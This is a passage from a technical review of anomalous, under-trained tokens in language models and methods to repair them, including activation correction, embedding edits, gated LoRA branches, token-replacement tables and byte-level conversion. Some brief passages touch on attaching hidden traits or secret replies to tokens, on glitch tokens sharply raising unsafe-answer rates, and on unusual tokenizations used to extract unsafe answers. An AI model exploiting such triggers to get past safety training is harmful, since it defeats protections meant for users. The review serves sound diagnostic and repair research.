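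Africa and Holmes directly compared trained and untrained rows. They repeated their procedure with a token whose row was random numbers, and with one that kept the unmodified row of "thing". Fine-tuning could attach the trait to both, but the trait was easy to trigger by accident. With the random row, typing the letter z brought the trait back in Qwen. A random typed token produced about half or more of the change in the model's internal state that these untrained tokens caused, but only 12 to 40 per cent of the change that the trained token caused.

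The network apparently processes a token with an untrained embedding row much like any other odd input. This could help with repetition, because a copying rule learned from some under-trained tokens might extend to others. It would hinder spelling, because each token needs a different answer. Random strings also drew the secret replies from Llama 2 and Vicuna, which may be another example of a learned response spreading to other odd inputs.

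Repairing a token also takes more training than teaching the model a single fixed reply to it, because a normal token has to work in any sentence. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose developers added tokens for poorly served languages and trained only the new rows on 600 billion tokens of text. This recovered most of the performance lost in the change of vocabulary, but they had to train the whole model to recover the rest. The expansion was large and covered several languages, so repairing a few hundred tokens should need far less text.

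Further pre-training does not guarantee a well-trained embedding row either. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) extended the vocabularies of two small Llama 3.2 models for Estonian and continued their pre-training. When the researchers added the tokens in the simplest way, the embeddings still showed signs of under-training afterwards.

The meaning that a token's embedding lacks is sometimes available elsewhere in the network. *Token Distillation* (2025) adjusted a new token's embedding until a frozen model's internal states matched those it had when it read the same string as several older tokens. This worked better than training the embedding to predict the next token in ordinary text. The method requires a model that already understands the string when it is split into several tokens, as GPT-3 did with "Nitrome".

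There is little direct evidence on how long natural quirks last. *LLMmap* (2024) proposed identifying a model by asking it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", but left open how robust such a test would be. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, measured a natural trait through training. Models with random starting weights already prefer some tokens to others, and traces of these preferences remained after training on about ten billion tokens. The correlation with the starting preferences was only about 0.006, detectable over thousands of random inputs but far too weak to produce a visible failure. A quirk may therefore survive in the weights even if the model no longer fails on the token.

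## Repairs made inside the model

A developer who knows which of a model's tokens are anomalous can repair them directly instead of relying on general training to fix them. Three published methods do this inside the model. GlitchProber adjusts the model's activations as it runs, GlitchEdit replaces the tokens' embedding rows, and GlitchCleaner trains a small addition to some of the later layers. Each method intervenes in a different place, so their success rates are also evidence about where the failures occur.

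### GlitchProber: correcting activations

An activation is the number that a neuron, one unit of a network, produces for a particular input. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded activations in Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model while it tried to repeat 6,425 anomalous tokens and the same number of normal ones. The activations for the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, near the output. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the network.

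Their repair makes the activations look more like those of a normal token. The program takes a random tenth of the normal tokens and searches the feed-forward layers for neurons that respond consistently. Some have an activation above 1 for more than 99 per cent of the sample, and others never exceed 1 for any of it. When an anomalous token arrives, the program changes the activation x of each of these neurons:

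x → x + β, if the neuron is normally active

x → x / α, if the neuron is normally quiet

The values of β and α depend on the average gap between anomalous and normal tokens. The network then continues its computation from the corrected values. In Llama 2, the program intervenes only in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective. It does not change attention, to avoid disturbing the relations between tokens.

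In five chat models, GlitchProber repaired an average of 50.06 per cent of the tokens that had failed a repetition test. A cruder version, which always added 1.5 or divided by 4, repaired 36.79 per cent.

Neither version gives the network information about which token is in the input. The published algorithm calculates β and α once and applies them to every anomalous token, so the network must already have had the information it needed to repeat a token correctly. The embedding rows of the repaired tokens must have been distinct enough to identify them, and the later layers must have been making a wrong answer more probable than the right one. Since even the crude version worked for over a third of the tokens, the right answer may often have been only slightly less probable, as it seems to have been for the question-mark token in davinci-instruct-beta.

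### GlitchEdit: replacing embedding rows

GlitchEdit comes from the paper in which Tang and colleagues introduced the GlitchQuiz tests. It involves no training. Instead, it mixes the anomalous token's embedding row with the rows of nearby normal tokens. If e is the old row, n₁ to nₖ are the rows of k neighbours, and a is the neighbours' share of the mixture, then in its simplest form the new row is

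e′ = (1 − a) e + a (n₁ + … + nₖ) / k.

When Tang and colleagues later compared several repair methods, they allowed values of *a* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and values of *k* from 1 to 10. These settings give 100 possible mixtures for each token, besides the original row. The program evaluates each mixture by the model's resulting behaviour and keeps the original row if the edit fails.

GlitchEdit changes the row directly, but it can add only information that the neighbours' rows contain. A word fragment may have neighbours with similar letters or uses, and mixing in their rows would then move its row towards values the network has learned to use. If pre-training never updated the row, its nearest neighbours are probably arbitrary and would be little help with spelling. The new row also has to remain distinct. With a = 1 and k = 1, it would be an exact copy of another token's row, and the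 network could not distinguish the two tokens.

The edit also changes the token's output row if the model has tied embeddings, but not if it has separate input and output tables. With separate tables, GlitchEdit can't help a model that reads the token correctly but has learned never to output it, unless the model can write the string with shorter tokens.

### GlitchCleaner: training a branch for the failing tokens

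*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) is the closest test of targeted fine-tuning, because it trains a model on correct answers about the tokens that the model gets wrong. Fan, Li and Li also started with Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model. They excluded 229 of its 32,000 tokens, mostly ones that the tokenizer never produces from text, and asked the model to repeat each of the rest. It failed on 4,743. Zhang and colleagues had found more failures in the same model with a similar question, probably because, unlike Fan, Li and Li, they did not supply the opening words of the answer.

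The training data consists of questions about these tokens, in the wording of the repetition test, with the correct answers. Fan and colleagues froze all the original weights, including both the embedding and output tables, and trained only LoRA matrices in layers 19 to 28. They chose the feed-forward layers because the gap between anomalous and normal tokens widened most there. Each of these layers multiplies its input X by two matrices and combines the results as

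σ(XW₁) ⊙ (XW₂),

where σ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. GlitchCleaner replaces both W₁ and W₂ with a matrix of the form

W′ = W + λ (s/r) AB.

Here A and B are the trained matrices, s is a scaling factor and r is the rank, which limits the number of independent directions in which the branch can change the result. Fan and colleagues set both s and r to 4. In Llama 2 this amounts to about 1.2 million trained weights, or 0.02 per cent of the model.

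Before the model answers, the program checks the prompt against the list of anomalous tokens and sets the gate, λ, to 1 if it finds one and to 0 if it doesn't. A single listed token switches the branch on for the whole prompt and answer. With no listed token, the model computes exactly as it did before the repair. The gate would not help with a fault like the gambling phrases from OpenAI's models, because those appeared in response to ordinary prompts.

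Fan and colleagues tested GlitchCleaner on the five models that Zhang and colleagues used. Each group made its own list of failing tokens, so the two columns of repair rates are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Failing tokens (GlitchCleaner's list) | Repaired by GlitchCleaner | Repaired by GlitchProber, in its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,743 | 88.76% | 62.58% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2,539 | 94.80% | 37.60% |
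| Qwen 7B | 27,686 | 88.79% | 48.11% |
| Gemma 2B | 29,831 | 69.38% | 48.77% |
| Yi 6B | 5,985 | 92.68% | 53.26% |
| Mean | | 86.88% | 50.06% |

On three newer models, the repair rate was between 93.73 and 98.44 per cent. Fan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on separate datasets of spelling and length questions, which repaired 94.43 per cent of the spelling failures and 92.45 per cent of the length failures.

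These rates are high, but the test used the same tokens and wording as the training. It therefore shows that a small branch can learn thousands of corrections, not that the corrections carry over to other tokens or questions. The branch might have memorised the answers, since its 1.2 million weights amount to about 250 for each of Llama 2's failing tokens. Its low rank makes this somewhat less likely, because in each layer it can add only combinations of four fixed patterns to the result of each matrix. That is better suited to strengthening a general copying rule than to storing thousands of unrelated answers. Training the branch on half the failing tokens and opening the gate for the other half would show whether it had memorised the answers or learned a general rule.

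Most of the tokens repaired in Llama 2 were probably not under-trained either. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the smallest Llama 2, less than half a per cent of 4,743, although Fan and colleagues describe anomalous tokens as essentially untrained. GlitchCleaner did worst on Gemma 2B, where Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens. Under-trained tokens may be harder to repair, but they can't fully explain the result, because GlitchCleaner left 9,134 tokens unrepaired in that model. Gemma 2B was also the smallest of the five models and had the most tokens to repair.

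### The three methods on the same ten models

Tang and colleagues ran all three methods on the ten models whose vocabularies they had tested in full, and kept the same three-test rule.

| | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fix rate | 24.63% | 58.39% | 70.73% |
| Lowest | 12.35% (Gemma-4-E4B) | 50.77% (DeepSeek-VL2) | 59.12% (Gemma-4-E4B) |
| Highest | 36.19% (Gemma-4-31B) | 66.37% (Gemma-4-31B) | 81.28% (Gemma-4-31B) |
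| Normal tokens that began to fail | 382 | 182 | 713 |
| Mean preparation time | 2.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Mean increase in response time | about 9.2% | none | about 1.0% |

The comparison appeared in the paper that introduced GlitchPatch, a rival method that changes the tokenization and scored higher than all three, at 85.10 per cent. Five of that paper's six authors had also worked on GlitchEdit. They had an interest in showing that GlitchPatch was better, but no obvious reason to rank GlitchCleaner above their own earlier method. The ranking of the three internal methods is therefore more trustworthy than GlitchPatch's lead over them.

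GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did considerably worse in Tang and colleagues' comparison than in their own papers. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, GlitchCleaner's repair rate was 95.09 per cent in its own paper and 68.07 per cent in the comparison. The comparison's stricter definition of failure explains little of the gap, because when Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures, the mean repair rates fell slightly, to 68.3 per cent for GlitchCleaner and 22.9 per cent for GlitchProber.

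Changes in wording could explain part of GlitchCleaner's drop if its branch had learned to answer one particular question. They are a less plausible explanation for GlitchProber, whose rate halved even though it trains on no answers. The two studies also compiled their lists of failing tokens differently, and Tang and colleagues may not have reproduced the methods exactly. Tang and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner made 713 normal tokens fail, and suggest that the branch slightly affects tokens it was not meant for. With the gate Fan and colleagues describe, this should happen only if the prompt also contains a listed token.

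GlitchEdit's main published result concerns unsafe answers, so it has no comparable figure.

All three methods worked better on larger models. GlitchCleaner repaired 68 per cent of the failing tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 78 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same vocabulary. In Gemma 4, its rate rose from 59 per cent in the smaller model to 81 per cent in the larger one. The larger models did better even though they already handle many of the tokens that the smaller ones get wrong, which should leave them with the harder cases. Whether a repair works apparently depends on how capable the rest of the network is, as well as on the token.

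### What a successful repair says about the fault

If GlitchEdit repairs a token, the failure depended on the token's embedding row, and a better row was available. The original row was usually at least partly at fault. An exception would be a token that the model recognises but refuses to repeat, because a different row might work by disguising the token.

GlitchCleaner leaves the token's input row and every layer before the branch unchanged. If it repairs a token without memorising an answer, the input row must already have carried enough information to identify the token. Even a memorised answer requires an input row the network can distinguish from others. The output row must also have been usable, unless the model wrote the string with shorter tokens.

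Many anomalous tokens can be fixed either by changing only their embedding rows or by leaving the rows alone and training later layers. The fix rates of GlitchEdit and GlitchCleaner add up to more than 100 per cent in all ten models, so the two methods must have repaired some of the same tokens. On average, the overlap is at least 29 per cent of all anomalous tokens. It makes little sense to blame these failures entirely on the rows or entirely on the later layers, because the two are badly matched and changing either can improve the match.

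Fine-tuning often leaves the embedding table almost unchanged, but it could still repair many anomalous tokens through the other layers, as long as the training examples contain those tokens.

### The tokens left unrepaired

The ten models had 265,098 anomalous tokens in total. GlitchCleaner failed to repair 79,158 of them, GlitchEdit 110,716 and GlitchProber 201,484. Tang and colleagues do not say how many tokens all three methods failed to repair, but the share cannot be more than about 29 per cent on average, which is the share GlitchCleaner left unrepaired. If the methods failed independently, it would be about 9 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, because a token that is hard for one method to repair is likely to be hard for the others.

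The 7,033 tokens that GlitchCleaner left unrepaired in Llama-3.1-8B could include all of the model's severely under-trained tokens, if it has about as many as the 556 confirmed in Llama 3 8B. GlitchCleaner could therefore have a fix rate of 70 per cent and still fail on every token like " SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers would have to report results for under-trained tokens separately to show whether this happens.

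These tokens could be hard to repair because their embedding rows may be too similar for the later layers to separate. A branch that leaves the rows frozen would then have little information for telling the tokens apart. The tokens may also need much more training, as Gemma 3's unused tokens did when Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them. A natural test would be to give such a token a new, distinct row and then train the later layers.

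### Effects beyond the three tests

Repairs carried over only partly to more realistic tasks. On three such tasks from Tang and colleagues (answering questions about names, copying sentences and completing code), the five models averaged 45.2 per cent before repair, 46.8 per cent with GlitchProber, 51.9 per cent with GlitchEdit and 57.9 per cent with GlitchCleaner.

GlitchCleaner evidently did more than teach the models to answer the test questions. However, it repaired about 71 per cent of the anomalous tokens in these five models, so the 12.7-point gain works out at about 18 points per repaired token. Many tokens that passed all three tests after the repair must still have caused errors, although some errors would occur with any token.

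The three methods reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the models' average scores on four standard benchmarks by 0.04 to 0.18 percentage points. The drop was small partly because the repairs were rarely triggered. Only 1.9 per cent of the benchmark questions contained an anomalous token, or about 3 per cent if each benchmark counts equally. If the repairs affected only those questions, a loss of 0.18 points would mean that the answers to about 6 per cent of them went from right to wrong.

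Other tests of GlitchProber found larger losses. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 45.3 to 41.7 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When Fan and colleagues applied GlitchProber to Yi 6B, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 40.71 to 11.22 per cent. With GlitchCleaner, the five models' average maths score fell only from 31.43 to 31.04 per cent.

Fan and colleagues call their method lossless, but this is strictly true only while the gate is closed. Gemma 2B's maths score fell from 10.99 to 9.33 per cent and its MMLU score rose from 38.14 to 40.27. The gate probably opened on many of the questions, because the list for that model contains almost 30,000 tokens.

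Anomalous tokens can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, and repairing them helps restore it. In the tests published with GlitchEdit, Tang and colleagues reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36 to 2.87 per cent. In the later comparison, the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers 23.4 per cent of the time. GlitchEdit lowered that rate to 8.8 per cent, and GlitchCleaner lowered it to 15.6 per cent.

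### Fine-tuning all the weights

The simplest way to train on anomalous tokens is to fine-tune the whole model, with no branch or gate. Zhang and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 3,000 repetition exercises, and it severely damaged the model's other abilities.

| Benchmark | Before | After fine-tuning | With GlitchProber instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 31.5% | 23.8% | 30.1% |
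| Writing code, one attempt (HumanEval) | 12.9% | 0.9% | 10.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.3% | 22.9% | 41.7% |

The fine-tuned model did no better on MMLU than guessing among the four options. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may have become so prone to repeating strings that it no longer answered in the required form.

Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on the failing tokens and found less damage. The same Llama 2 model's MMLU score fell from 46.38 to 42.34 per cent. Across the five models, the average score fell from 50.77 to 49.03 per cent on MMLU and from 31.43 to 25.46 per cent on school maths. The damage evidently depends heavily on the training data and settings.

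Both papers report the losses caused by full fine-tuning, but neither reports how many tokens it repaired. The losses are probably avoidable. Zhang and colleagues trained only on repetition, whereas Xu and colleagues avoided such losses by mixing their spelling exercises with ordinary assistant training. A developer could do the same with copying exercises for the tokens known to fail.

It is unclear why GlitchCleaner does so much less harm than full fine-tuning. It changes far fewer weights, and its gate keeps those changes switched off for most prompts. Running the trained branch with the gate always open would separate these two explanations and show more directly what ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on these tokens does to a model.

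## Repairs that change the tokenization

Post-training and the internal repairs do not change the tokenizer. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) points out that flaws in a vocabulary become fixed and carry through training into deployment. However, the same string can usually be tokenized in several ways. " SolidGoldMagikarp" can enter GPT-2 as one token or as several shorter ones, and a program between the tokenizer and the model can replace one form with the other without changing any weights.

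If the failure then disappears, the single token was the cause. ChatGPT's apparent change of tokenizer in 2023 could not show this, because the model changed at the same time.

### Deleting merge rules

The simplest way to stop a tokenizer from producing a bad token is to delete the merge rule that creates it. In the GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They deleted the final merge of every token that had failed the repetition, spelling or length test, retokenized every string in the vocabulary and ran the tests again.

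The deletions fixed 36.82 per cent of the failing tokens in Llama and 40.73 per cent in Qwen, but they also broke 9.73 and 6.48 per cent of the normal tokens. Since most tokens are normal, the deletions broke more tokens than they fixed. They fixed about 8,100 and broke about 10,300 in Llama, and fixed about 12,000 and broke about 14,200 in Qwen. The share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 17.17 to 18.91 per cent in Llama and from 11.86 to 12.74 per cent in Qwen.

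The fragment "rastructure", which fails in Qwen3.8-27B, shows how this happens. The tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" by first forming "rastructure" and then joining it to the letters before it. Deleting the merge that forms "rastructure" also blocks the second merge, so "Infrastructure" reaches the model as three tokens, and the model fails on a common word that it handled correctly before. The repair has little benefit, because people rarely type "rastructure" by itself.

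Undoing more merges, which splits the string into smaller pieces, did not reliably raise the fix rate. In Qwen the rate rose to 44.23 per cent at the second level and fell to 38.61 per cent at the third, while in Llama it fell and then rose. In both models, each further level broke more normal tokens.

### A tested replacement for each token

GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules in place. After the tokenizer runs, the program looks up each token in a table and replaces any listed token with others that spell the same bytes. "Infrastructure" is not in the table, so it stays whole, while "rastructure" by itself can be replaced.

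To find the possible replacements, the program treats the boundaries between a string's bytes as points on a line and links two points whenever a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from the first point to the last is a way of writing the string in normal tokens. A route can use any normal token in the vocabulary, not only the pieces from which the tokenizer built the failing token. When Tang and colleagues restricted the search to those pieces, the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50 to 73.82 per cent.

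The program ranks the routes by how often their tokens, and pairs of neighbouring tokens, fail a few preliminary questions. It then tries out the eight most promising on the model. A candidate must correctly answer one question each on repetition, spelling and length. Twelve more questions determine its score:

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02 · A/8.

P is the number of the twelve questions the model answered correctly with the original token. F is the number of wrong answers the candidate corrects, R is the number of correct answers it makes wrong, and A is the number of tokens it adds, which may not exceed eight. Suppose the model answered six questions correctly with the original token, and a candidate corrects five of the other six, makes one correct answer wrong and adds two tokens. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the required minimum of 0.05.

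The highest-scoring candidate enters the table if it also passes four final questions. Tang and colleagues measured the fix rate with another set of wordings, so it does not just reflect success on the questions that guided the search.

Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10 per cent of the failing tokens, ranging from 80.50 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The average share of the vocabulary that failed fell from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent. No normal token broke, but the design guarantees this because normal tokens never trigger a replacement. In a more informative check, accuracy on normal tokens next to a replaced one changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

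Most of the improvement came from choosing a separate replacement for each token. The table compares this with fixed rules that also act only on the failing tokens.

| Replacement for a failing token | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the last merge | 38.38% | 41.86% | 43.53% |
| Undo two levels of merges | 35.07% | 45.03% | 44.21% |
| Undo three levels of merges | 39.21% | 39.69% | 41.81% |
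| Single characters or bytes, any length | 47.58% | 51.29% | 53.89% |
| Sequence chosen by testing | 85.00% | 87.50% | 89.00% |

Splitting the string into single characters repaired only about half of the tokens, which is surprising because it gives the model the exact spelling. Some of the remaining failures may come from the unusual presentation, since a model that reads a word letter by letter may treat it as a misspelling and correct it. For these tokens, how the string is split matters as much as avoiding the bad token.

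Trying several candidates also gives a nearly correct answer more chances to rank first. However, GlitchPatch repaired 71.83 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's failing tokens when it tested only one candidate for each, so repeated attempts explain only a small part of its success.

Two further results suggest that the models also understood the strings better. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after an anomalous one in running text. The repair left these 32 tokens unchanged, and the average loss on them fell by 3.8 per cent. On the three practical tasks that had exposed failures in five of the models, average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent, about 10 points more than with the best internal repair. For example, one model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but with a replacement it correctly described it as a library of icons.

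For most of the failing tokens, then, the models could handle the string in another form, but post-training had not taught them to do the same with the single token. Targeted training could also have fixed many of these failures. GlitchCleaner's training repaired 70.73 per cent of the failing tokens on average, so at least 56 per cent must be repairable by each method alone.

### What a replacement table cannot fix

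In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the failing tokens, or 5.00 per cent, cannot be written with other normal tokens. They are single bytes and other short units, so no smaller tokens can replace them. GlitchPatch repaired about 92 per cent of the rest. Its fix rate rose with the number of alternative sequences available, from 85.4 per cent for tokens with one to three alternatives to 98.7 per cent for those with more than 50.

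Long under-trained tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" should be good candidates for this method, because replacing them with shorter tokens avoids their embedding rows. The model can also repeat the string by writing the shorter tokens, which avoids the output row. This is an advantage over GlitchCleaner, which has to work with the original rows.

GlitchPatch changes only the text that the model reads, so it would not prevent the gambling phrases from OpenAI's models either.

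As with GlitchEdit, a replacement could work by disguising a word that the model refuses to repeat. This is plausible because other researchers have used unusual tokenizations to obtain unsafe answers. In Tang and colleagues' own safety test, however, GlitchPatch reduced unsafe answers from 23.4 to 6.1 per cent.

The table also works for only one version of a model. Fine-tuning can change which tokens fail and which replacements work, so the developer has to rebuild the table afterward. Building it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors. Rebuilding it would also let the developer directly compare the failing tokens before and after fine-tuning.

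### Reading text in unfamiliar pieces

GlitchPatch relies on language models being able to read token sequences that their tokenizers would never produce. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured this ability in three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They split the questions at random or into single characters, and calculated how much of its normal score each model kept.

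| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best on normal text also did best on text split into unusual pieces. This may help explain why GlitchPatch repaired more tokens in Llama-3.1-70B than in Llama-3.1-8B, although both use the same vocabulary.

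Changing the tokenization improved accuracy on some tasks. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct text tokenized as single characters, its accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent at counting letters and from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left. These errors were therefore partly due to the original tokenization.

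But on CUTE, the benchmark of letter-level tasks, the same model's score fell by 15.3 points when its input was split into single characters. The tasks include manipulating letters as well as spelling, and the unfamiliar input may have made the instructions harder to follow.

### Pre-training or instruction tuning?

Zheng and colleagues also tested which stage of training gives models this tolerance. They gave requests split into single characters to versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 (a tuned version of Llama 3.1) from successive stages of training. They measured the share of words in each answer that were among the 10,000 most common in English, the rate of grammatical errors, and how often another model chose the answer over one produced from normally tokenized text.

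The base models did very badly, with at best 31.7 per cent of their words on the list. One base model began its reply to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Supervised fine-tuning brought much of the improvement, before any preference training.

To find out which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers trained a small Llama base model on several versions of the same data. After training on ordinary questions and answers, 78.6 per cent of the words in the model's answers were on the list. This fell to 7.0 per cent when they removed the markers between question and answer, and to 18.1 per cent when they kept the markers but replaced each exchange with a single passage cut in two. The model had to learn that a reply is a separate turn, which need not continue the style of the text before it.

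Answering fluently and recognising words are different skills, so Zheng and colleagues tested recognition separately in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the base and instruction-tuned models a word split into unusual tokens and asked them to repeat it, correcting any typing errors. The base model succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the tuned model 92.0 per cent. They then showed the models two words, one misspelled and the other correct but unusually split, and asked which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2 per cent and the tuned model 55.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

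Pre-training had therefore already taught the model to recognise the words, although both versions treated the unusual splits as spelling errors. The base model apparently imitated these errors, while instruction tuning taught the model to answer fluently despite them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that robustness arises during instruction tuning, but this is true only of the ability to answer fluently.

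This is one of the few direct comparisons of a base model with its tuned version, although it used ordinary words rather than anomalous tokens. It suggests that a base model could also benefit from a replacement table, because it can already read strings split into unfamiliar pieces. It also confirms that free-form answers are a poor basis for comparing base and tuned models.

### Characters divided between two tokens

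A string can cause a failure even when its tokens' rows are well trained. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied tokens that begin or end partway through a character. For example, when the three-byte Devanagari letter ट comes before the Chinese character 能, Qwen2.5's tokenizer puts the first two bytes of ट in one token and the third in another with all of 能. When asked what "ट能" means, the model did not recognise the first letter. When the same text was split between the two characters instead, the model correctly explained that they come from different writing systems.

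To rule out under-training as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's measures and used only the better-trained half. They combined incomplete tokens into pairs that mix two scripts and so would rarely occur in training text. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with similar ranks. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it with any of four prompts.

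| Model | Complete tokens | Incomplete tokens | Same text as the incomplete tokens, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command-R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

For Llama and Mistral Nemo, these results are strong evidence that the tokenization caused the failures. The new sequences were longer and the tokenizer would never have produced them, so they should have been harder to repeat if the model had processed both versions equally well. In EXAONE, half the strings still failed, and Command-R did slightly worse than before. Jang and colleagues suggest that Command-R's much larger vocabulary may be responsible, but they could not establish the cause.

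All five models were instruction-tuned, so post-training had not prevented these failures. Training on every pair would be impractical, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer allows about 71,000 pairs of incomplete tokens and Command-R's about 1.5 million. Examples of copying mixed scripts might teach a more general skill, but Jang and colleagues did not try this. A table of single tokens would also not show the problem if each token passes alone and only the combination fails.

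Jang and colleagues recommend removing incomplete tokens from the vocabulary before training, or allowing merges only at character boundaries. Either change would prevent these failures in a new model but cannot fix an existing one.

### Converting a model to read bytes

A more radical remedy is to convert an existing model so that it reads and writes bytes. A method for this, published in *Nature* in 2026, takes less than 1 per cent of the training that a byte-level model normally needs, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, describes the method and its use in converting the 7-billion-weight base model of Olmo 3.

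The converted model, Bolmo, keeps the original network but adds small networks before and after it. The first reads the bytes and groups them into patches, usually the same pieces of text the old tokenizer would have produced. The original network processes one patch at a time, and the last network uses its output to predict the next byte.

In the first stage of the conversion, the researchers freeze the original network and train the new parts to imitate the old model on 9.8 billion tokens of text. The new parts learn to place the same boundaries, produce similar internal states after four layers and assign similar probabilities to each piece of text. In the second stage, the researchers train the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. Because this changes the original weights, an improvement after conversion is weaker evidence that those weights were sound than an improvement after retokenization.

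| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter tasks in English (CUTE) | 56.9% | 78.6% |
| Letter tasks in other languages (EXECUTE) | 55.1% | 71.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| Writing code, one attempt (HumanEval) | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| Writing code, best of 16 attempts (HumanEval) | 71.1% | 74.7% |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training in general, not to the use of bytes. Bolmo is also somewhat slower than Olmo 3, generating about 125 bytes a second instead of 150. The team also converted versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 for the *Nature* study, as 何 (2026) reports in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, but has tested the method only on models with up to about 8 billion weights.

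Bolmo's best results on letter tasks evidently came from combining direct access to the letters with training on 75 million tokens of exercises in the style of the CUTE benchmark. Access to bytes does not fully explain the gains, because three earlier byte models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored between 50.8 and 54.2 per cent on CUTE, slightly below Olmo 3. The exercises do not fully explain them either, because Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo after further training on the same data.

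The tests of Bolmo did not cover anomalous tokens, but its design suggests which failures would disappear. Bolmo has no output rows for the old tokens, so it cannot have learned to avoid one of them as a unit. It also receives every byte separately, which gives it the spelling of strings whose old embedding rows contained no spelling information.

Some anomalies could survive, because Bolmo keeps the old embedding rows. At each byte, it adds the row of the longest old token that ends there:

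eᵢ = (row for byte i) + (row for the longest old token ending at byte i).

A model converted from GPT-J in this way would still add the token's poor row at the end of " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it would probably group the whole name into one patch. Further training would change the row only if the name appeared in the training text. The spelling information from the bytes might overcome the poor row, but this would need to be tested. Minixhofer and colleagues found that a larger first network could generally replace the old rows without loss of performance, so a developer could remove this possible source of failure.

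A model that reads bytes can still count badly or hold a wrong association with a name that it reads correctly. It can also produce bytes that do not form valid text. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that any byte-based vocabulary smaller than the full set of Unicode characters has this risk, unless it cannot represent some characters.

The conversion also provides evidence about where a model stores what it learns in post-training. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and calculated how its inner layers differed from the base model's. When they added these differences to Bolmo, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent. The post-trained Olmo 3 scored 66.9 per cent.

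Bolmo gained the full benefit of Olmo 3's post-training without any of its changes to the embedding and output tables. Minixhofer and colleagues found that post-trained models generally keep their abilities when the base model's tables replace their own, especially in larger models, though there are exceptions. Post-training can therefore greatly change how a model responds to requests while making few important changes to the table rows where the fault in many anomalous tokens lies.
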